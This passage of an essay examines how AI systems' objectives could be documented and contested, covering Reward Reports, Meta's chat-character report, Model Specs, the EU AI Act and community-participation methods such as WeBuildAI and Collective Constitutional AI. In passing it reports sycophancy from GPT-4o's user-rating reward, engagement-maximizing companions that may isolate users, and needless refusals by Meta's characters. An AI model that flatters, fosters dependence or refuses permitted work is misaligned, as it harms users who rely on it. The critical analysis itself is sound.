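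The objection is much weaker if the limits apply to the system instead of the person. A rule against the companion timing its messages to keep Ana at home would still leave her free to spend every evening with it. Leaving the developer alone wouldn't be neutral either, since the developer has already decided that the companion should maximize return visits.

People can also set limits for themselves. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who wants five minutes on social media, knows they will want thirty once they log on, and installs an app that cuts them off. Ana could likewise tell the companion not to message her on Fridays. Her earlier self would then have authority because she gave it that authority, and she could take it back.

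The objection still applies to systems that try to improve people's values. Kanwal and Tran suggest that intervention may be needed where existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence, and someone would have to decide which preferences those are. A companion can stop pulling Ana away from her friends without trying to steer her back to them. Steering her back against her present wishes would be ends paternalism, and a company that profits from her attention is poorly suited to do it.

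## Recording what a system optimizes for after release

People can object to what a system optimizes for only if they know what that is, and a company can change it with any update. Kanwal and Tran want developers to state in the design how far a system may change people's preferences. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that no design can settle such questions for good, because words like "safe" are vague and mathematics alone can't make them precise.

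Dobbe and colleagues illustrate vagueness with an old puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop it from being a heap, but removing enough of them does. Some philosophers think a sharp boundary exists and we just don't know where it is. In AI, Dobbe and colleagues connect this view with efforts to learn people's exact preferences from their behavior. Others think no boundary is correct, which in AI supports rejecting some systems outright, such as facial recognition. Still others think each community sets the boundary by how it uses the word, which leads to agreed measures such as statistical tests of fairness.

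All of these responses leave a gap. Preferences can be hard to observe without surveillance or manipulation, rejecting a system doesn't produce a better one, and communities disagree about what is fair. The remaining problems are "hard choices", the philosopher Ruth Chang's term for choices between options that matter to a similar degree but in such different ways that neither is better and they aren't equal.

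Suppose a company can make its companion chatbot either warmer, so that lonely people enjoy their evenings more, or more likely to encourage them to see friends. Better data could show how each version affects people's moods and friendships, but not how much a pleasant evening should count against a friendship. A developer who combines mood and friendship into one score decides how much each counts, usually without asking the people affected.

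Dobbe and colleagues therefore want permanent channels for dissent, which they define as deliberate feedback that differs from earlier inputs and challenges the basis of agreement on the design. A demand that the company stop counting return visits as success meets this definition, but a thumbs-down doesn't, because it rates one reply within a scheme the company has chosen.

Such channels would operate throughout development. When a team defines the problem, it has to involve enough people to make its decision legitimate and still be able to decide. When it chooses what the model will represent, it can leave out things that matter or include things people don't want a computer to judge. Testing has to cover real use as well as the written specification. After release, people need to be able to leave the system or propose changes to it. If people still disagree about whether to build the system,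 not building it should remain an option.

The argument about the limits of formalism is convincing, but it is less helpful when objections conflict. Someone still has to decide whose objection counts and when it is strong enough to change the design, and those choices can be hard too. The paper is also conceptual, so it doesn't test whether channels for dissent make systems safer.

### The six parts of a Reward Report

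Gilbert also led the work on Reward Reports, which give people who might object a record of what a system optimizes for. Gilbert and colleagues divide the document into six parts:

| Part | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when this reward applies, and whom to contact |
| Optimization intent | The goal, performance metrics, oversight metrics and known failures |
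| Institutional interface | Whom the system affects, and how they can contest its decisions |
| Implementation | How the reward works, where the data come from, and how often the model is retrained |
| Evaluation | Test results, how well they predict behavior in use, and the standards the system has to meet |
| System maintenance | When to revisit the report, what triggers an earlier update, and a changelog |

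Performance metrics include everything in the reward, plus any other figures the designers use to tune the system. Oversight metrics are figures the developer monitors but leaves out of the reward, such as differences in performance between demographic groups. The developer has to explain why they aren't in the reward and why they need monitoring. Metrics kept out of the reward can reveal problems that the reward hides. For its GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI used clicks from users both in the reward and as a test result.

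Update triggers are events that require the developer to revisit the report ahead of schedule. For example, a safety metric might cross a threshold, or a designated group of stakeholders might demand an audit. The changelog records each change, the reason for it, and how the system's behavior compared with what earlier versions of the report assumed.

One of the examples imagines a program that advises self-driving cars near a California highway exit, to prevent stop-and-go traffic. With the published settings, its reward is

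$$r=25-|25-v|-0.1\sum_i\max(1-h_i,\,0)$$

Here v is the overall speed of traffic in meters per second, and h_i is the gap in seconds between self-driving car i and the vehicle ahead. The formula lets outsiders check how the designers traded speed against following distance. Below the target speed, one extra meter per second adds as much reward as ten cars with no gap would subtract. The direct penalty for tailgating is small, though training also discourages crashes, because they end a simulation early and forfeit later rewards.

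The changelog for this example records that the simulated road, at 500 meters, was too short for traffic waves to form. The developers discovered the flaw when the deployed program earned less reward than the simulation had predicted, and they extended the road to 800 meters.

A model card, a common form of AI documentation, describes a model's intended uses and test results. Gilbert and colleagues argue that even a new card for every version wouldn't explain why the designers chose a particular way of learning or what evidence would change their minds, and wouldn't track how a series of updates affects people over time. A Reward Report covers all of this, and its changelog connects each update to earlier expectations.

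### What the BlenderBot 3 example left blank

Gilbert and colleagues wrote a Reward Report for Meta's BlenderBot 3 with help from the team that built it. Its performance metrics include thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and its oversight metrics include the share of messages on unsafe topics. Users reacted positively to only about 4% of the largest model's messages and flagged about 1% as off-topic. Because people voted so rarely, the chatbot may have been much less helpful or appropriate than the votes suggested.

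The gaps are at least as informative as the completed fields. Meta had not published how often it would retrain the model, how it would weigh users' data against paid annotators' labels, or what would lead it to revise the system. The field for how Meta measured the reward is empty. Users could downvote a reply and comment on it, but had no other direct way to contest what the chatbot did. The changelog lists no updates to BlenderBot 3 as of January 2023.

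The document is also unclear about the objective. One field lists goals that include keeping up a conversation and learning from feedback, while another describes the reward as minimizing safety risk. Even with the developers' help, outsiders could not clearly determine what the system was optimizing for.

The format appears to be little used. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the original examples themselves and set up a public repository for others to contribute to, but no major AI company appears to publish Reward Reports on its own products. Jason Weston, who worked on BlenderBot 3, co-authored Meta's 2026 report on its chat characters, which doesn't use the format.

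### A Reward Report for Meta's chat characters

That 2026 report by Nie and colleagues is unusually detailed, so it contains the information for many of the fields. The last column lists what its main text leaves out.

| Field | What Meta published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Greater breadth and depth of engagement | What "depth" counts, such as messages or minutes |
| Performance metrics | Scores based on annotators' choices, predicted user reactions, and engagement in A/B tests | The weight of each signal in each version |
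| Oversight metrics | Needless refusals, preachy tone, violations of character instructions, and others | Any measure of users' well-being or dependence |
| Known failures | V12's overfitting, endless replies, overused phrases | Any findings about harm to users |
| Recourse | Users can react to replies and report characters | A way to contest the goal |
| Performance standards | Safety tests, and a 65% ceiling on win rates | The scores needed to pass the safety tests |
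| Update triggers | Very high win rates, or a large gap between the two win rates | Any trigger that people outside Meta can use |
| Changelog | Engagement results for V8 to V15, and the lesson from V12 | A full list of changes to the reward, and any entry after V15 |

The most important missing measure is users' well-being. Nie and colleagues describe the product as centered on "entertainment, social connections and well-being", but none of the metrics they list tracks how users are doing. The closest is the share of the characters' replies with positive sentiment, which rose from about 45% to 60%. This measures how cheerful the characters are, but cheerful characters can still keep users away from their friends.

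The oversight metrics that Meta did publish seem to have been useful. Needless refusals fell from over 20% to under 5%. When emojis surged in V11 and V12, the team changed its annotation guidelines and training data to reduce them. But once a team trains against an oversight metric, the metric becomes a performance metric and is less useful as an independent check.

The dates are also unclear. According to the abstract, deployments ended in April 2025, but according to the introduction, the team worked through the same 15 versions until September. Meta published the report in March 2026, and it doesn't show what the characters were optimizing for by then. Meta may know the answers to all these questions, but users who want to object have to do so without them.

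### Published statements of intent

OpenAI and Anthropic publish detailed accounts of how their models should behave. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and has since posted dated revisions. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in 2023 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. Outsiders can compare the versions and criticize the changes, so these documents partly serve as changelogs. Anthropic also uses its constitution in training, so the document has some influence on the objective.

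But neither document records all the signals that the company optimizes. In February 2025, the Model Spec already included an instruction against sycophancy. Two months later, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, which had been trained with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Adding the reward didn't require a change to the Model Spec, and the public learned about it only when OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. A changelog entry before the release would have given outsiders a chance to question the reward, although they might not have foreseen the result either.

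Anthropic's 2026 constitution tells Claude not to flatter people or optimize for engagement, but it doesn't state how much users' ratings count in training or which metrics decide a release. Sharma and colleagues came closer to a Reward Report when they tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models favored disempowering replies. Readers need to know both what the company intended and what the training signal rewards, because a signal can look reasonable until someone compares it with the intention.

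### Feedback loops in the EU AI Act

Companies publish these documents voluntarily, but the EU's AI Act will require some companies to deal with feedback loops. Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that possibly biased outputs influence the system's future input, and must address any such loops with appropriate mitigation measures.

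The rule fits the earlier example of a bank whose risk scores make default more likely, if the credit model keeps learning. It fits most of the systems covered so far much less well. High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, but generally not social feeds or companion chatbots. Even for high-risk systems, the rule addresses bias, not changes in what people want. It also applies more clearly to a system that updates itself than to one that engineers retrain and release as a new version.

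*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, alongside changes such as a hospital's switch to a new X-ray machine. Developers will need to distinguish these causes because they require different remedies.

The requirement does not apply yet. An amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, and the National Law Review reports that it postponed the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The Act presumes that systems meeting its official technical standards comply with the corresponding rules. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management was ready, so developers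 had little official guidance on what counts as appropriate mitigation.

The Act also provides for monitoring after release. According to the AI Act Explorer, this should help developers deal sooner with risks from systems that continue to learn. Developers would also have to report serious incidents, such as deaths, major damage to property or violations of fundamental rights. A gradual change in users' values would be hard to report as such an incident.

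### Whether documentation changes behavior

No studies seem to have compared teams that keep Reward Reports with teams that don't, so the evidence is indirect. Facebook's experience is discouraging. Its researchers documented how the "meaningful social interactions" formula encouraged attacks by political parties, but the company was still reluctant to extend a correction to all posts if doing so would reduce the metric. Good records are of limited use when decision-makers care more about the metric than about the problems recorded.

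Connecting a record to a decision should help. After V12 failed, Meta used its records of successful and failed versions to set the 65% ceiling on win rates. But a rule like this can cover only what the company measures. The ceiling is meant to protect engagement, and none of Meta's published metrics would support a similar limit on users' dependence.

Companies have some good reasons not to publish everything. Political parties adapted their posts to what Facebook's formula rewarded, and publishing the exact weights would make that easier. A company could publish the signals and their approximate importance, and give the exact weights to an independent auditor.

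A Reward Report is more likely to change what a company does if someone outside the product team can invoke its triggers. For Meta's characters, one trigger could be a survey finding that people randomly given access to the characters saw their friends less often than people without access. In the report, Meta could commit to pausing updates that increase engagement until it had investigated the finding, and could give a panel of users the right to demand the survey.

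## Giving communities a say in the objective

A Reward Report lets people object to an objective after a company has chosen it, but communities could also help choose it. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) proposes a process for this, based partly on how Facebook and YouTube changed their metrics. Stray found no record that either company had consulted the people it meant to help. Documents later showed that Facebook had surveyed users about which interactions they found meaningful, but answering a survey doesn't let anyone question the goal.

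### Stray's process

The company first decides which community it is trying to benefit. A navigation app that sends cars down a quiet street affects the residents, who may never use the app, so counting only users leaves them out. Treating all users worldwide as one community can hide harm to one city or age group.

The company and the community then choose a measure of well-being. Public statistics offer many candidates, such as life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 or the quality of people's support networks. Many are too expensive to collect at scale or don't fit the product, so the company may have to design its own measure and check that it works. Measured polarization, for example, can fall because a minority has stopped speaking. Adding up individual satisfaction doesn't show whether groups tolerate each other.

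Next, the company uses the measure both to judge the product team and to guide the algorithm. Judging the team matters because a team responsible for well-being might find a better remedy than a new ranking formula, such as replacing the ranking with a chronological list.

Finally, the company checks what happened to people and revises the measure. Stray points to a method in an engineering standard, IEEE 7010, that compares users with non-users before and after a change:

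$$\text{effect}=(U_{\text{after}}-U_{\text{before}})-(N_{\text{after}}-N_{\text{before}})$$

U is the average well-being of users and N is that of non-users. If users' life satisfaction falls from 6.8 to 6.6 while non-users' rises from 7.0 to 7.1, the estimated effect is −0.3. This assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the product, and that the product doesn't affect non-users. If a companion app keeps people at home, their friends may become lonelier too, and the formula would then understate the harm. Stray knew of no published example of such a comparison.

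The whole process has to be public enough for the community to take part. Stray thinks giving each person more settings would not replace this process, because choices that suit each individual can still add up to a bad result for everyone.

The process is sensible, but it does not specify how a community should take part or what happens if the company dislikes the answer. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* describes a similar community-led approach at a university during the COVID-19 pandemic. A university can identify its members far more easily than a social network can identify everyone it affects.

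### Allocating donated food

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let a community set the trade-offs in an algorithm directly. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers take surplus food from shops and other donors to charities. Dispatchers chose which charity got each donation, often based on convenience, and 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas would be fairer but could mean longer drives.

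The 23 participants were staff, volunteers, donors and employees of the charities. Each repeatedly chose which of two charities should get a donation. The charities differed in things like distance, local poverty and how recently they had received food. From these choices, a program learned how much each factor mattered to that person:

$$U_i(x)=\beta_i^{\top}x$$

Here x lists the facts about a possible match, β_i holds participant i's weights, and U_i is the resulting score. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, try them on new cases, and choose whichever of the two models represented them better.

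For each new donation, everyone's model ranks the charities and the system combines the rankings by the Borda rule. With m charities, the one in position k on a list gets m − k points. Suppose three people rank a nearby charity first, a medium-distance one second and a distant one last. Two others rank the medium-distance charity first, the distant one second and the nearby one last. The nearby charity gets 6 points, the medium-distance one 7 and the distant one 2. The medium-distance charity wins as a compromise, even though a majority preferred the nearby one. The system shows dispatchers the scores and how each group ranked the options, to help them decide.

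When Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on past donations, they found that its recommendations would have distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, with no loss of efficiency. The test did not change where any food went. Participants considered the algorithm fair, and the exercise revealed inconsistencies in staff decisions. Lee's research group has since been looking for ways to scale up the method with an international food rescue organization, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Current Projects*.

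The people who eat the food had the most at stake but did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these people usually don't know how the food reaches them and that the nonprofit had no contact details for them, so employees of the charities represented their interests. Participation took a lot of time even in this small, cooperative organization, and only 15 participants completed every session, including just two of the six donors.

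### Voting on a chatbot's principles

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried giving the public a say in a chatbot's training. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, ran the project together. It used Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges which of two answers better fits a principle from a written list, called the constitution, and developers train on those judgments.

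The team recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own after 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, hateful or unclear statements, and requests that training on principles couldn't fulfill, which left 275 statements.

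To select from these, the team used a measure called group-aware consensus:

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

A program sorts participants into opinion groups by their votes, estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with a statement, and multiplies these probabilities to get the statement's score. It found two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. A statement that 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with scores 0.45, while one with 75% agreement in both scores 0.56, although its overall support is slightly lower. The team kept as many ideas as Anthropic's own constitution contained, which put the cutoff at 0.723. A statement equally popular in both groups therefore needed about 85% support, and more than half the statements missed the cutoff.

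About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same. The two did about equally well in language and mathematics, and the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. It was also two to three percentage points less representative of Americans' political opinions across the whole spectrum, probably because it more often declined to give opinions.

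These were research models, and Anthropic did not replace Claude's constitution with the public one. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, however, it said it had added one principle from this research to Claude's constitution, on respect for disability rights.

Adding a principle also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Huang and colleagues didn't test this directly, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow a particular principle. *STELA*, which collected rules for AI from particular communities, also found that the wording of some rules might be hard for human raters to interpret. Under one rule, the AI should give several perspectives on political issues but also say clearly when one side has much stronger facts.

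### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

In August 2025, OpenAI compared public opinion with its Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of at least five prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI chose prompts on which reasonable people might disagree.

A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was lower on political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is weaker support for the Spec than it seems, because OpenAI had previously trained the model on data about human preferences, which may account for some of the agreement.

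OpenAI used two approaches to find changes that would bring the Spec closer to participants' views. In one, a model proposed new wording and checked whether it improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher could pick up subtler points, for example that people would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but this approach is hard to scale.

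Staff then reviewed the proposals, adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. The adopted changes were to go into the next version of the Spec. OpenAI published the results before that update, so they don't show whether ChatGPT behaved differently afterwards. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant.

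Participants in OpenAI's and Anthropic's projects judged how a chatbot should answer, but they did not decide how much a thumbs-up should count in training or which metrics should determine a release. The reward can change while the Spec stays the same, as happened before the GPT-4o update, so public input on intended behavior can leave much of the real objective unchanged. The food-donation project went further by letting participants set the weights the algorithm would use.

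### Online communities as testbeds

Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026), in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, argue that developers should work with groups that already make decisions together. They define an online community as a group with a shared identity and norms, which includes the members of OpenAI's developer forum but not the users of ChatGPT. Suitable communities have hundreds to hundreds of thousands of members, enough for real disagreement but few enough for discussion.

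Researchers would start with a community's rules, guides and past debates, so that members don't have to explain everything again. They would then bring the model's outputs into the community's normal discussions. Members would be partners who could question the model, change the criteria for judging it, or refuse to take part.

One of the paper's hypothetical examples is a mental health support forum, where a moderation model has to protect members without silencing people who describe painful experiences. Isolated ratings would produce a compromise between removing too much and removing too little. When members discuss the problem together, they find a solution that none of the original ratings contained: posts about past struggles get a warning, and posts that encourage harmful behavior in the present are removed. The researchers then add a model that distinguishes past from present.

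Criteria can also change as people apply them. In another example, volunteers rate how severe obstacles on sidewalks are, and an AI assistant suggests ratings. Some volunteers keep correcting its ratings of uneven pavement. A discussion shows that severity depends on a person's mobility device, so the researchers replace the single rating with several. In a training set assembled before that discussion, the corrections would look like disagreement or noise.

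Giving communities a say in the objective makes it somewhat easier to tell legitimate change from drift, because many communities keep old versions of their rules along with the arguments for changing them. A company can use these records to see whether members gave a reason for a new standard, but it can't assume that the reason was good or that the product didn't influence it.

The proposal is promising but mostly untested as a whole. Its detailed examples are invented, though the paper cites successful work in which Wikipedia editors helped build and audit models that assess the quality of edits. Deliberation can favor organizers and frequent contributors over people who mainly read. Open discussions also attract bad actors, and some communities are tired of researchers. Zent and colleagues accept these limits and agree that participants may deserve payment.

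### An older idea: society in the loop

*Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) extends the engineering idea of a "human in the loop", such as a pilot who supervises an autopilot, to society as a whole. One pilot is enough because everyone on board wants to land safely. But a driverless car designed to protect its passengers may put pedestrians at greater risk. Society therefore has to agree on which values to trade off and who ends up worse off, and then check that the system complies. Rahwan describes society-in-the-loop as human oversight plus a social contract.

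Rahwan would let the public express its expectations through many channels, including surveys. One survey about dilemmas for driverless cars had collected over 30 million decisions. Zent and colleagues are more skeptical of surveys that take decisions out of context, and prefer to consult people who will live with the result. Their approach suits a moderation tool that mainly affects one forum, but it can't settle how cars should treat pedestrians, because they don't form a community with its own rules and moderators. General-purpose chatbots face the same problem, and Zent and colleagues leave open how to combine what many communities want in one model.

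### When people disagree

Suppose 60 users of a companion app want it to message them every evening and 40 want no messages. Both groups' second choice is messages only on evenings the user picks, which 90% of each group would accept. Neither group would accept the other's first choice.

| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | About four messages a week | Nobody asked for this |
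| Borda voting | A message every evening | Forty people get their last choice |
| Approval across groups | Messages on chosen evenings | Someone has to propose the option |
| Separate versions | Each group gets its first choice | Ignores effects on friends and family |
| Deliberation | Depends on the discussion | Active members may dominate |

The Borda count gives 120 points to nightly messages, 100 to messages on chosen evenings and 80 to no messages. Group-aware consensus gives chosen evenings 0.81 and the other two options zero. The rules can therefore pick different winners even when everyone's opinions are known, so choosing a rule is itself a decision about values.

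*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the public constitution amounts to a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair, since the selection measure kept the larger group from outvoting the smaller one. But the measure protects only groups that the clustering program finds. Suppose 5% of each group belong to a religious minority, and all of them reject a statement that 90% of the others support. Agreement is still 85.5% in each group, so the statement scores 0.73 and passes.

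Requiring approval across groups also leaves the hardest questions unanswered, because statements that divide people drop out. The developer or the model then settles those questions some other way. Huang and colleagues likewise left the model to resolve conflicts between the principles that passed. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research.

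Separate versions work better for differences in taste, such as a preference for short answers, than for choices that affect other people. A version that follows each user closely may also reinforce preferences the user acquired from the product. Deliberation can find a better option than any on the original list, but if it doesn't, someone still has to apply one of the other rules.

### Participation inside the loop

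A product may already have shaped the values people bring to a consultation about it. Long-standing members of an online community know it best, but they have also had the longest exposure to its algorithms. Huang and colleagues excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because their pilot studies had produced poor data without this filter. The filter also removed the people whose views chatbots were least likely to have influenced.

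*Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* suggests asking people in advance, and in general terms, what they want. Preliminary research it cites found that most American users, across political groups, would choose more accurate, nuanced and friendly content. Answers to general questions are less shaped by scrolling habits, but they also hide trade-offs. For example, people who say they want a friendly chatbot may not want friendliness at the expense of accuracy. It makes sense to record people's general aims before they use a product and ask about concrete cases later, because a gap between the two sets of answers shows where the product may have influenced them.

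A comparison group with little exposure to the product would provide stronger evidence. Its members wouldn't need to set the rules for a product they barely know, but their answers would show how users' values differ from those of similar people. People who have just switched an algorithm off wouldn't be suitable, as the experiment on X's feed showed. Random assignment would help separate the product's effect from differences in who chooses to use it. To tell whether the product had distorted users' values or taught them something, researchers would also need to ask how the change came about.

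#### Consultations that go out of date

A single consultation records what people wanted at one time. WeBuildAI let participants retrain their models if their beliefs changed during the study. But a model that votes automatically will keep reflecting its owner's old views until someone updates it. Judgments of what is engaging can go out of date within weeks, as Meta found with its chat characters, though moral values may change more slowly.

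The usual remedy is to survey a panel regularly, but this can reveal a problem without giving anyone the power to fix it. Facebook had asked a panel of thousands about meaningful content for years, according to a 2018 investor call that Stray quotes. Yet the company kept its metric even after users complained about their feeds.

Panel members' views can also change along with the product, or because taking part teaches them about it. Lee and colleagues found that building models made participants more aware of how algorithms work. A company could add newly recruited people to each round and compare their answers with those of long-term members. If only the long-term members' answers changed, taking part in the panel would be a likely cause.

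#### Consultations that companies can ignore

In OpenAI's project, participants supplied rankings and employees decided what to change. OpenAI said changes to the Model Spec's highest-level rules were less likely. It had reasons to keep control, since rankings of single answers can't reveal risks such as mass political persuasion. But participants had no way to challenge a decision to reject a change. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment to help keep humanity in control. That would be more convincing if the public could overrule the company on some decisions.

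Critics call consultation without influence "participation washing". Zent and colleagues review arguments that machine learning projects tend to extract work from participants, because developers want systems that generalize far beyond the people who helped. A new model can make participants' work obsolete before they benefit from it. The burden often falls on marginalized groups who take part because they want someone to listen. These criticisms apply more to companies that build general-purpose chatbots than to 412 Food Rescue, where participants could expect to benefit from the algorithm they helped design.

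Giving communities binding power over the objective would address the problem most directly. Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026), in *Designing for Proactive Accountability*, draw on Detroit's food sovereignty movement and argue that marginalized communities often have little power over technology until after it has harmed them. Refusal is one form of power, and *Power to the People?* (2022) counts abstaining as a way of participating, but a community that declines to help with a model may still be affected by it.

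There is little direct evidence on what happens when participants have binding power, because neither OpenAI's survey nor the public constitution gave it to them, and WeBuildAI was designed to advise dispatchers. Lee and colleagues mention one system that public opposition did stop. Boston developed software to make school start times fairer across racial groups, but it overlooked other things that mattered to families, and after protests the city did not adopt it. This shows that affected people can block an algorithm when a public body has to answer to them, but not that they would design a better one. A private company may also face less pressure.

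Giving a panel of users binding power can also entrench a product's influence. If ChatGPT's most attached users could have decided in August 2025, they would probably have kept GPT-4o, whatever its effect on them. A safer panel would include non-users and former users, and could block a change or demand an investigation but not choose the whole objective.
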